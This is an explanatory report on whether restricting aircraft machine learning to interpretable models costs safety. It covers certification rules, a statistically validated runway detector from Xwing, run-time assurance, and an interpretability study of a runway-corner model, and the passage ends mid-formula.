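# Interpretable models and machine learning in aircraft and other safety-critical systems: does the restriction cost safety?

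## The claim and the certification rules behind it

In machine learning, a training program sets the numbers inside a model from example data, instead of a programmer writing out rules. Aircraft makers want it mainly for jobs that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Before such software can be used on passenger flights, its maker needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Both authorities designed their approval methods for code that people write and other people can read. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress in image recognition, consists of thousands or millions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads code.

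One approach is to allow only interpretable models on aircraft, meaning models whose structure a person can read and follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of one-variable curves. Another is to treat a neural network as a black box, which assessors judge only by its inputs and outputs. The dispute is over whether allowing only interpretable models would leave aircraft less safe than they could be.

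### The claim and its three premises

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Durand, Dubois and Moss argued against restricting machine learning to interpretable models. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a San Francisco company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and Moss was a doctoral student at Stanford. They proposed to certify a runway-finding network by estimating how often it fails, and they explained in one short paragraph why they would not look inside it. They argued that new network designs appear too fast for anyone to certify each one separately, and that a restriction to interpretable models would limit capacity (the range of input-output relations a type of model can represent) and performance, "ultimately preventing the safety improvements offered by machine learning". In their view, understanding the network's inner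 layers might help with debugging but is unnecessary for the certification argument (the reasoning and evidence by which an applicant shows an authority that a system is safe enough to approve), which depends on how the whole system performs.

The paragraph is an argument from engineering judgment. Durand and colleagues report no interpretable runway detector that they built and found worse. It also packs together several claims that could fail separately:

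1. Restricting engineers to interpretable models lowers performance.
2. The lost performance is lost safety.
3. The measured performance of the whole system can carry the certification argument without explanations.

Whether a gap in accuracy affects safety depends on the system around the model. Suppose an interpretable detector misses a few more runways than a neural network does from four miles away. If satellite navigation guides the aircraft until it is much closer, those misses may not affect safety. The same misses at half a mile, with no other guidance working, could be very dangerous. Even if restricting aircraft to interpretable models did reduce safety, the restriction could still be worth having if measured performance turned out to be too weak a basis for a certificate on its own.

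The engineers' common view that the restriction lowers performance has some support. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French industrial and academic working group, rates linear models as easy to interpret but poor on complex problems or problems with very many input variables. It rates neural networks as effective when there are very many input variables. This is a rule of thumb about families of models, with no aircraft test behind it. It gives much less reason to expect a loss of performance in a collision-avoidance system, which may work from a handful of distances, speeds and angles, than in a system that processes camera images, which have hundreds of thousands of input values.

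### How an authority approves aircraft software

Approval starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and work out what would follow if each one stopped or gave a wrong output. The severity of that outcome determines how rare the failure has to be and sets the function's development assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour required in developing it. The probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large airplanes.

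| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) or less | B |
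| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion figure from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together. If a large aircraft has around 100 distinct failure conditions that could each kill people, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

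Durand and colleagues applied this process to their runway detector. In their illustrative hazard table, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic, which puts it at level A. A missed runway is major, which puts it at level C, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Because this limit is per approach, it cannot be compared directly with the hourly figures in the table above.

An applicant cannot rely only on measuring the failure rate for the worst failures, because the test would take too long. If a system fails with probability p per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, so a clean record of that length gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one airplane. For a rate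 of one in 10,000 approaches, the same calculation gives 30,000 approaches, which is a lot of flying but not an unreasonable amount, and is much easier to do in a simulator if the simulator is accurate enough.

Engineers can replace some test flying with calculation by combining the known failure rates of separate parts. But the FAA warns that a purely quantitative analysis is generally not enough to show that a failure is "extremely improbable", its term for one-in-a-billion failures, because the analysis is too uncertain. The FAA also forbids designs in which any single failure leads to catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability.

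Failure rates suit parts that wear out, such as pumps, better than software, where a coding mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it. The authorities therefore rely on development assurance, which is disciplined work on requirements, design and testing, checked at each stage and more extensive at higher levels. Conventional software is assigned a level but no failure rate of its own. Durand and colleagues keep the process rules for the assigned level, but they also give the learned component a failure probability, as an engineer would for hardware.

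### Tracing requirements to code, and why it breaks down

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, centers on traceability. The applicant must link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines, and the test results. The links run both ways, to show that the programmers implemented every requirement and that they added no extra code, which matters because extra code can cause unintended behavior in flight.

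A requirement might be that the autopilot must never command a bank angle above 25 degrees. A programmer implements it with one line that sets the commanded bank to 25 if it exceeds 25. A tester commands 40 degrees and checks that 25 comes out, so the test fails if somebody deletes the line. A reviewer can trace the requirement to the line and the test, and the line back to the requirement.

Now take one weight in a runway-finding network, a number that multiplies a signal on its way from one layer to the next. Say its final value is 0.0731. Training arrived at that value through thousands of small corrections, each of the form

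new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how fast the error on a small batch of training images would grow if the weight increased. With an old weight of 0.0742, a learning rate of 0.02 and a gradient of 0.055, the correction is 0.0011 and the weight lands on 0.0731. The full list of such corrections is a complete history of the number, and it is useless to the reviewer. The requirement is to detect the runway, and thousands of other weights share in that job. If somebody sets this one to zero, perhaps no test fails, or perhaps detection gets slightly worse in haze. The reviewer has no link to draw in either direction.

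Durand and colleagues give three reasons for the breakdown. A network has so many parameters, with different subsets active for different inputs, that nobody can follow the effect of a single one. The parameter values come from data and are not derived from physics or from a requirement. The intermediate layers build up representations that people cannot interpret. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also describes the links from higher-level requirements down to a learned component's implementation as "broken".

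Interpretable models share some of these problems. A short rule list learned from flight data also has thresholds that do not come from any requirement. But a reviewer can judge whether each threshold makes sense given the requirement, and can see at once if the list contains a rule nobody wanted. An interpretable-only policy would therefore restore part of what traceability provides, especially the check for extra behaviour.

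An interpretable model would not supply a requirement where none exists. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, points out that nobody can describe every way a runway may look across weather, light and sensor errors. Developers collect images instead. They must then describe the operational design domain (ODD), the listed conditions in which the system may operate, with their expected frequencies, and show that the images represent it. The survey adds that training may introduce behaviour that the usual checks neither measure nor prevent.

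### A frozen network can be deterministic

Randomness enters a neural network during training, through the starting weights and the order of the examples. Once training ends and the developers freeze the weights, running the network is fixed arithmetic, and on suitable hardware the same image gives the same answer every time. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, makes this point in its glossary of the field and adds that early certification efforts concentrate on frozen models. The FAA likewise separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing and which it regards as a research topic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI governance can take from aviation, is therefore mistaken about the networks that applicants want to certify when it treats neural networks as non-deterministic by design and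 as breaking the rule that the same input gives the same output.

So the obstacle is predicting how a frozen network will respond to an image nobody has tried, not randomness in its output. A tester can repeat a test as often as she likes, but a camera in flight almost never produces the same image twice. Anyone who reads the code for the hand-written bank limit can see what happens at 26, 40 and 90 degrees. With a network, a small change in the input can sometimes produce a large change in the output, and reading the code doesn't show where this will happen.

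The technical literature has not settled whether measured performance can be relied on. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers can establish only by experiment how well a model performs on new inputs. They also caution that the usual performance scores do not readily relate to safety objectives. For example, the average error over a test set does not give the chance of a dangerous output on a given landing approach.

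Mathematical proof would avoid the sampling problem, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, puts the practical limit of one leading proof method at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a modern vision network has. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Durand and colleagues also rely on more than the score. Conventional software in the larger system checks their detector's output and compares it with other navigation sources, so "the whole system" includes a lot of engineering that reviewers can trace in the usual way.

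### Two kinds of explanation and four people who want one

Explainability is the degree to which a person can get reasons for a model's outputs. An interpretable model provides those reasons directly, since anyone who reads its rule list is reading the actual computation. A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map marking the pixels that most affected a detection, comes from a separate method applied after training and can be wrong about the network it describes. Delseny and colleagues found that methods for proving such explanations correct were still lacking. They also noted that if someone did extract a complete causal account of a network, engineers might as well use that account in the aircraft instead of the network.

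The distinction matters for policy because an authority could allow black-box models and still ask for post-hoc explanations of them. Durand and colleagues reject both the interpretable-only restriction and the need for explanations, but a reader can accept one rejection without the other.

Vidot and colleagues name four people in aviation who may want an explanation, and they want it for different purposes.

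The developer wants to find faults. A well-known image classifier used the snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies, and a tool that highlights the snow immediately shows a developer what to fix.

Delseny and colleagues argue that when an automated system hands back control, the pilot must grasp the situation and the available actions very quickly, and that details of the model's internal logic may do harm by slowing the pilot's reaction.

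After an accident, investigators want to know the root cause and the other circumstances in which the same network would fail. These circumstances are hard to find by inspection because they result from training and nobody wrote them down.

The certifier wants grounds for confidence before any of this happens. Durand and colleagues concede that explanations can be useful in development and in post-accident analysis, so their objection concerns only explanations for the certifier. Vidot and colleagues expect that authorities may ask for explanations where the safety level is high enough, and EASA has made explainability central to its plans. Delseny and colleagues list as an open question the extent to which certification needs it.

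Critics of the black-box position reply that interpretable models often perform as well as black boxes, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for high-stakes decisions in general, so the restriction may sacrifice little or no safety. They also argue that test results cannot support a certificate unless someone knows what the model relies on, because a cue that worked throughout the tests may be missing in service.

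## A runway detector judged by its measured failure rate

Durand and colleagues applied their argument to one example, a camera system that helps an autonomous cargo aircraft line up with a runway. They worked from a hazard table to an estimated failure probability, so the example is a good test of their third premise, that measured performance can be enough to support the certification argument without explanations. The estimate was 58 times the limit, but they used the shortfall to show what an applicant would do next, so it doesn't count against their method. It is harder to determine what the estimate measures and how much of the safety case depends on parts of the aircraft other than the network.

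### From camera image to aircraft position

Vision-based landing adds to the guidance an aircraft gets from GPS and the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio beams that mark the approach path. A front-facing camera takes an image, and the runway detector, the only learned component, marks the four corners of the runway and estimates the uncertainty of its output. A pose estimator calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from those corners, a tracker follows the corners from one image to the next, and a health monitor checks the results for consistency.

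The pose estimator relies on the fact that a runway's apparent width is the camera's focal length times the runway's true width, divided by the distance to it. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 30 meters wide appears about 32 pixels wide from one nautical mile (1,852 meters). If the detector places the corners 2 pixels too far apart, the computed distance is about 110 meters too short. A detector can therefore find the right runway and still cause an error in the aircraft's estimated position.

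The detector may miss no more than one runway in 10,000 approaches, but the applicant must also follow the development process for level C. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) found that a developer could meet all of DO-178C's level D objectives for a trained network. They treated the network as a low-level requirement, a specification detailed enough to write code from. This works because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. Level C does, and Dmitriev and colleagues judge the traceability objective unachievable for a network.

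They also point out that code coverage, which normally shows reviewers whether the tests have exercised all the code, means little for a network that runs the same arithmetic on every image. In one experiment they cite, a single random input covered 100 percent of the code. For the detector itself, the applicant therefore has to rely on the measured failure rate in place of process evidence it cannot produce.

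Durand and colleagues had 35,997 images. They trained the network on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones, and used 4,067 real images from 10 more flights to choose between versions. The other 3,488 images, from nine flights, formed the certification set. Under their policy, a separate team holds this set, runs the finished network on it, and gives the developers only the results. Images from the same landing never appear in both the training set and the certification set, because neighboring frames look nearly identical and would make the test too easy.

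They also recommend training on every runway the aircraft will use, which for Xwing's cargo airline meant 65 airports. They call this "healthy" overfitting. Overfitting usually means that a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones, but an airline with fixed routes meets few new runways. The policy is sensible for performance, but it makes the test less informative about what the network has learned, because a network that recognizes the hangar beside each runway could score as well as one that recognizes runways.

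### How Bayesian safety validation works

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to draw test cases at random, in the proportions expected in service, and count the failures. When failures are rare, nearly every test passes and adds little information. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) describe a method that concentrates tests where failures are likely, then corrects the estimate for that concentration. Xwing funded the work, and Moss is also an author of the certification paper. The method has five steps.

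1. The engineers describe the operating conditions as a list of numbers, x, and assign each combination a likelihood p(x). In the demonstration, x has two entries: the distance to the runway and the glide slope angle, which is the steepness of the approach path. A flight simulator turns each x into an image. The result f(x) is 1 if the detector misses the runway in that image and 0 if it finds it.
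2. They fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that estimates the result for conditions nobody has tested. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions tend to give similar results. For every x it gives a predicted chance of failure, f̂(x), and an uncertainty, which is large far from any tested point.
3. The surrogate then determines three new test points. One lies where the uncertainty is greatest, with extra weight on likely conditions. Another lies on the predicted border between success and failure, where f̂(x) is 0.5 and the product f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) is at its peak. The last is a random draw from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x).
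4. They run the real detector on those three points, refit the surrogate with the results, and repeat. After T rounds they have used 3T tests.
5. They compute the failure probability from the finished surrogate.

The quantity they want is the share of the operation in which the detector fails:

P(fail) = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx

Because the test points don't follow p(x), a plain count of failures would be far too high. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each point:

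P(fail) ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ)

Here q(x) is the distribution that the points actually came from. If the sampling makes some condition ten times as common as it is in service, each failure there counts for a tenth. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues replaced the real system with the surrogate and evaluated it at all 250,000 points of a 500-by-500 grid, where the formula becomes

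P(fail) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

with ĝ(x) equal to 1 wherever the surrogate puts the chance of failure at 0.5 or more. Suppose four distance bands account for 60, 30, 9 and 1 percent of the operation, and the surrogate predicts failure only in the farthest one. The estimate is 1 percent, even if half of all the test images came from that band.

The estimate was within 1 percent of the true value after 999 tests on three artificial problems with known answers. When Moss and colleagues fitted the same surrogate to points from standard sampling schemes, the errors were 26 to 58 percent on the problem they designed to resemble the runway detector. So the method is efficient, at least with two variables and failures that cluster.

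The estimate can also be badly wrong if the search misses a failure region. On a problem with two separate failure regions, a version that only refined borders was off by 94 percent, because without exploration the search can settle on one region and miss the other. The full method was off by about 4 percent with the same 90 tests. But it still cannot account for a failure region that none of its tests come near. If the detector fails only at a narrow range of sun angles and no test lands there, the surrogate predicts that the range is safe.

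### An estimate of 5.8 failures in 1,000

Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped after 33 rounds and reported a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, above the limit of 10⁻⁴. Stopping early makes the estimate less precise but doesn't affect the detector. Moss and colleagues ran 333 rounds on an Xwing runway detector and reported the same failure probability. Their estimate settled after a little over 400 tests. They found 571 failures in 999 images, where random sampling would have produced about six.

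Durand and colleagues then suggest three options for an applicant. The first is to narrow the operational design domain, for example by switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which they say would meet the limit. The second is to improve the network in the regions where it fails. The certification team would tell the developers which kinds of conditions cause failures but withhold the failed images, so that nobody trains the network to pass the test. The third is to fly some of the test points in a real aircraft, to check both the simulator and the surrogate's predicted boundary between success and failure.

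If a neural detector can meet its requirement through the first remedy, working over a shorter range, a less capable interpretable detector might meet the same requirement over an even shorter range. Durand and colleagues mention, but do not test, older methods that could replace the neural detector, such as hand-designed image features combined with a simpler classifier.

The measured failure rate and the requirement also use different units. Moss and colleagues define a failure as one missed runway in one simulated image, while the requirement is a limit per approach. At 100 knots, the last four nautical miles take 144 seconds, and a camera taking 10 images a second would produce 1,440 images. If each image had an independent 0.58 percent chance of a miss, an approach would contain about eight misses on average, and almost every approach would contain at least one. If a failure instead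 meant ten seconds without any detection, independent misses would almost never cause one.

Neither calculation is realistic, because misses come in runs. When the aircraft is too far away, the detector will miss the runway in image after image until the aircraft gets closer. An applicant would have to decide how long a gap in detection matters and measure how often gaps that long occur. Durand and colleagues compare the per-image figure directly with the per-approach limit, which is acceptable in a demonstration but would not be in a certificate application.

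### How much can testing show?

Showing that the detector meets its limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure, because n trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. Xwing's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week with pilots, so cameras on every flight could have recorded 30,000 approaches in about 75 weeks. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and the number of approaches needed to about 47,000.

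The certification set contains 3,488 images, but they come from only nine flights. Images from the same flight share the weather, the light and often the airport, so they are far from independent. If each flight counts as one trial, a perfect result shows only that the failure probability per flight is below about 28 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the simulated tests.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), is the classic account of why testing cannot demonstrate a failure probability as low as one in a billion. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission and calculated that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure. They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they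 appear and projecting the improvement. For one experimental program, the projection required 23 fixes, and finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the returns diminish. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In test data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that in a safety-critical system there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make things. This warning applies more strongly to a neural network, because retraining can change every weight, whereas a programmer fixing a fault may change only a few lines.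 An applicant who uses the second of Durand and colleagues' remedies has a new network, and the old network's clean record is weak evidence about it.

Even so, neither work rules out measuring a failure probability of one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli call hourly failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ "moderate" and judge measurement infeasible only for lower rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, goes further and argues that where engineers can quantify software reliability, following a standard alone may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that quantifying it won't be practical for every system. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development measures, such as the rate at which testers find defects. The reason, in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that the available methods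 did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". That applies to predictions from the development process, so it doesn't exclude measuring a finished detector directly.

The black-box position is therefore defensible for a level C detector but not for a level A one. Durand and colleagues themselves note that EASA regards the failure probability as necessary but not sufficient. The detector is at level C only because the rest of the aircraft is supposed to keep a missed runway from leading to anything worse, so much of the argument depends on those other safeguards.

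### What the other layers have to catch

The detector never moves the controls directly. The system discards detections with confidence below 0.7. The health monitor then checks whether the corners form a plausible runway, whether that runway is the expected one, and whether the computed position has suddenly jumped. Other software compares the result with GPS, inertial sensors and ILS. Durand and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that the redundancies and safety layers bound the network's output.

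Suppose, setting aside the mismatch of units, that the detector fails with probability 5.8 × 10⁻³ and the other layers catch a fraction c of those failures. The system meets the limit if

5.8 × 10⁻³ × (1 − c) ≤ 10⁻⁴

which gives c ≥ 0.983. The other layers must catch about 98.3 percent of the failures, or all but one in 58.

The 98.3 percent is in effect a requirement on the fallback. A monitor can always flag that the detector has found no runway, but the aircraft then needs another source of guidance that is working at that moment, or enough height to climb away and try again.

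The calculation also assumes that 98.3 percent holds for the approaches on which the detector fails, which may be unusually hard for the monitor too. Low sun can blind a camera, and a health monitor that works from the same image suffers with it. Suppose glare affects 1 percent of approaches. The detector fails on half of those and on 0.08 percent of the others, which comes to about 5.8 failures in 1,000 overall. The other layers miss 40 percent of failures in glare and 1 percent otherwise, an average of 1.4 percent over all approaches. Multiplying the two averages gives 8 × 10⁻⁵, which appears to meet the limit. The true figure is dominated by glare:

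0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 × 10⁻³

That is 20 times the limit, with the same components and the same average scores.

Engineers have met this problem before, in software that runs several separately written versions of a program and takes a vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such joint failures are hard to rule out by testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The real rate could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

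Layers that use different physics from the camera are more convincing. Glare doesn't affect a GPS receiver or an ILS beam, so a comparison with either can catch errors that the health monitor shares with the detector. But if someone jams GPS and the airport has no ILS, the aircraft needs the camera most and can't check it against either signal. An applicant would have to calculate the failure probability separately for that situation.

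A wrong detection made with high confidence is worse than a missed runway. The detector might mark the corners of a parallel taxiway, and the pose estimator would then compute a precise position relative to the taxiway instead of the runway. Moss and colleagues don't count such errors, because they define failure as a missed detection. The illustrative hazard table lists an erroneous latitude as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million approaches. If the detector marked the wrong surface once in 1,000 approaches, the other layers could let through only one in 10,000 of those errors to stay within that limit.

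### Run-time assurance and its limits for cameras

This approach is a form of run-time assurance, which ASTM International describes in its standard F3269. A complex function that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, operates in normal conditions. A simpler run-time monitor, which engineers can verify in the traditional way, compares the function's output or the aircraft's state with fixed limits. If either crosses a limit, a switch hands over to a recovery function, which is also simple enough to verify. Strict assurance is then needed mainly for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

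A monitor suits a network that controls the aircraft, because engineers can specify the limits of safe behavior. Trusted sensors measure bank angle, speed and height, so the monitor can step in at a bank of 45 degrees without an explanation of why the network ordered the turn.

With a camera system, the monitor has much less to check against. No simple program can find the runway's true position in the image. If one could, the engineers would use it instead of the network. The monitor can only look for inconsistencies, such as corners that don't form a plausible runway, a sudden jump, or a disagreement with GPS. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, its output may pass the first two checks. A disagreement with GPS doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and the camera is partly there for the times when GPS is wrong.

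An aircraft can routinely climb away from several hundred feet and try again, but if fog or low sun caused the failure, the next attempt may fail for the same reason. Strict monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor rejects 1 percent of good approaches, an airline with 400 flights a week would have about four unnecessary go-arounds a week, and every extra approach carries some risk.

### Simulated images and assumed frequencies

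Moss and colleagues made their test images in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. A simulator can show the detector situations that would be too dangerous to fly, and it makes thousands of tests affordable. But the resulting failure rate is for simulated images. Real cameras collect dirt, raindrops and reflections, and real runways have worn paint and tire marks.

Moss and colleagues propose choosing some test points that are safe to fly and comparing flight results with simulator results. This would expose large differences. Showing that the simulator is accurate enough for a limit of 10⁻⁴ is much harder, because the applicant has to rule out conditions, even ones as rare as about one approach in 10,000, in which the simulated detector succeeds and the real one fails. If random flight tests are the only evidence, that again takes about 30,000 of them. Engineers can manage with fewer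 if they understand where the simulator is likely to be wrong and test there, but then the argument rests on their understanding as well as on measured performance.

The estimate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Both papers assume that the detector is used mostly near the runway, with distances following a bell curve cut off at zero and four nautical miles, but Durand and colleagues use a standard deviation of 1.5 miles and Moss and colleagues use 1 mile. About 18 percent of the detector's use takes place more than two miles out under the wider curve, compared with less than 5 percent under the narrower one. Beyond three miles the shares are 3.8 percent and 0.26 percent, so a detector that always failed at that distance would look 14 times worse under the wider curve. Oddly, both papers report the same estimate, 5.8 × 10⁻³, so at least one of them may describe settings other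 than those behind its result.

Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends largely on these frequencies and recommend learning them from recorded flights. That works for distance and glide slope, which every flight records, but less well for rare conditions. If smoke from a nearby fire affects one approach in 10,000 and the detector always fails in smoke, those failures alone use up the whole allowance.

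Smoke must also be one of the variables tested for the failure rate to account for it. The demonstration varied only distance and glide slope, so its estimated failure rate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ does not account for variation in weather, time of day or airport. Moss and colleagues say the method could extend to such variables, though the grid they used for the final estimate may not scale to many of them.

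The claim that explanations are unnecessary for certification is weakest here, because the applicant has to show that the operational design domain is complete, and knowing what the network relies on would help to complete it. If the network depends on the painted markings at the runway's end, the list of operating conditions should include snow and fresh asphalt. If it depends on a nearby building, the list should also include the building's demolition. If the developers overlook a condition, the certification argument has a gap that a measured failure rate cannot reveal.

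### What became of Xwing's project

In April 2023 Xwing announced that it had submitted its certification plan to the FAA and that its project was the first for a large uncrewed aircraft in the standard category to receive an official designation. The standard category covers ordinary passenger and cargo airplanes and has stricter safety standards than the experimental category (Axios, *One startup is a big step closer to pilotless commercial cargo flights*, 2023). The aviation news service AIN (2023) reported that Xwing was aiming for passenger-aircraft requirements because the Cessna Caravan it was converting already met them. Xwing and the FAA next had to agree on a document listing every rule that would apply. Durand et al. and Moss et al. both wrote that year that their work was supplementing this certification process.

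Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, bought Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024. In September 2026 Joby announced that a Caravan with the system had flown 3,199 miles across the United States in stages. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reported that a safety pilot was aboard but made no control inputs. Clubic's *Un avion autonome réalise le tout premier vol transcontinental presque sans pilote* reported that the FAA required the safety pilot and that the aircraft flew under an experimental certificate for research and development. Joby plans to sell a regional aircraft with the system but has given no date. Clubic mentions no FAA decision on the 2023 application, so it remains unknown whether the agency would accept the statistical argument.

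The flights so far can't show whether the detector meets the limit either. Case reports in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* that Xwing had completed more than 500 automated landings by the time of the sale, but does not say how many of them relied on the camera. Even if the detector had worked perfectly in 500 landings, the upper bound on its failure probability would be about 0.6 percent, or 60 times the limit.

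## A runway model judged by what it represents inside

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to almost the same task. They argue that good results on held-out images, which the developers kept out of training, cannot be enough to certify a runway model. All of them work at Stanford, and one, Mykel Kochenderfer, also worked with Moss on the method for estimating failure rates.

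Their argument starts with DO-178C, which treats testing as only one part of verifying ordinary software because no set of tests can show that errors are absent. A learned model adds another problem. It may score well by using a spurious cue, which accompanies the right answer in the available images but has no real connection to it, such as a hangar that stands beside the runway in every image. If the developers collect test images in the same way as training images, both sets contain the cue and the test can't expose it.

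Valentin and colleagues propose a minimum condition rather than a full explanation of the network, which they consider out of reach for now. The network should keep features of the runway separate from features of the picture's appearance, such as haze or color, and its answers should depend mostly on the runway features. Failing this condition would count against a network, but meeting it would not prove the network safe.

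### How the model locates the corners

The model has a narrower task than Xwing's detector. Valentin and colleagues assume that another component has already found the runway and cropped the image around it, so their model only has to locate the runway's four corners within the crop. At airports with parallel runways, they paint a small colored block in one corner of the image to indicate the intended runway.

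The model is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Here there are 256 patches, and each embedding has 384 numbers. The last step of the network, the head, scores every patch for each corner, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the positions of the patches:

corner k = Σₚ αₚₖ cₚ, with αₚₖ = exp(wₖ · zₚ) / Σ_q exp(wₖ · z_q)

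In this formula, zₚ is the embedding of patch p, cₚ is the position of its center, and wₖ is a list of 384 learned weights for corner k. If one patch gets a weight of 0.75 and its neighbor gets 0.25, the estimated corner lies a quarter of the way from the first center to the second. The head has only about 1,500 weights, so the model must do nearly all of the runway recognition earlier, when it computes the embeddings.

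Earlier work on visual landing used a convolutional network, which blends information from a wide area of the image into each of its internal values. Valentin and colleagues switched to a transformer because each of its embeddings stays tied to one place in the image, which makes the embeddings easier to analyze. They don't report how its accuracy compares with the convolutional version's, so their study can't show whether the switch reduced accuracy.

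The training images came from LARDv2, a public collection of runway approach images from the X-Plane simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. None of the images come from a camera on an aircraft. The "pretrained" version of the model started from a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of general images, and the "from scratch" version started from random weights.

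### Writing an embedding as a sum of atoms

A single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name. Valentin and colleagues assume that recognizable features correspond to directions in the 384-dimensional space of embeddings, and that each embedding is a sum of a few such directions. Dictionary learning is a way of finding the directions, which they call atoms, from data. With 512 atoms, each embedding becomes

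z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

where d₁ to d₅₁₂ are the atoms and at most eight of the coefficients x₁ to x₅₁₂ differ from zero. Suppose a patch shows the end of a runway in haze. Its embedding might be 3.1 times an atom for painted markings, plus 1.2 times an atom for the edge of the tarmac, plus 0.8 times an atom for haze. The algorithm supplies no such names. People have to work out what each atom stands for by looking at the patches where its coefficient is largest.

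To find the atoms, they use an algorithm called K-SVD, which solves

minimize ‖Z − DX‖² over D and X, with at most 8 nonzero entries in each column of X

Z contains the embeddings as columns, D contains the atoms, and X contains the coefficients. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the atoms fixed and finds coefficients for each embedding by taking the atom that matches best, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on the remainder. It then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error.

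Valentin and colleagues ran it on about 237,000 embeddings, and the atoms accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in them. The head uses the complete embeddings, including the variation the atoms don't describe. The embeddings came from the test images, so the study can't show how well the atoms would describe images from a fifth source.

### Runway content and picture style

The next step uses the fact that the four image sources show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. An atom that responds to runway edges should be active about equally often in all four, while an atom that responds to the simulator's artificial-looking grass should be active mainly in the simulator images. For each atom, Valentin and colleagues calculate the share of patches in which it is active, separately for each source, and then

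variation = standard deviation of the four shares / mean of the four shares

An atom that is active in 4, 5, 5 and 6 percent of patches has a variation of 0.14. One that is active in 19, 1, 0 and 0 percent has the same mean but a variation of 1.6. Atoms below the median variation count as content, and atoms above it count as style.

They then measure how much the head relies on each atom:

scoreⱼ = ‖W dⱼ‖ × average of |xⱼ|

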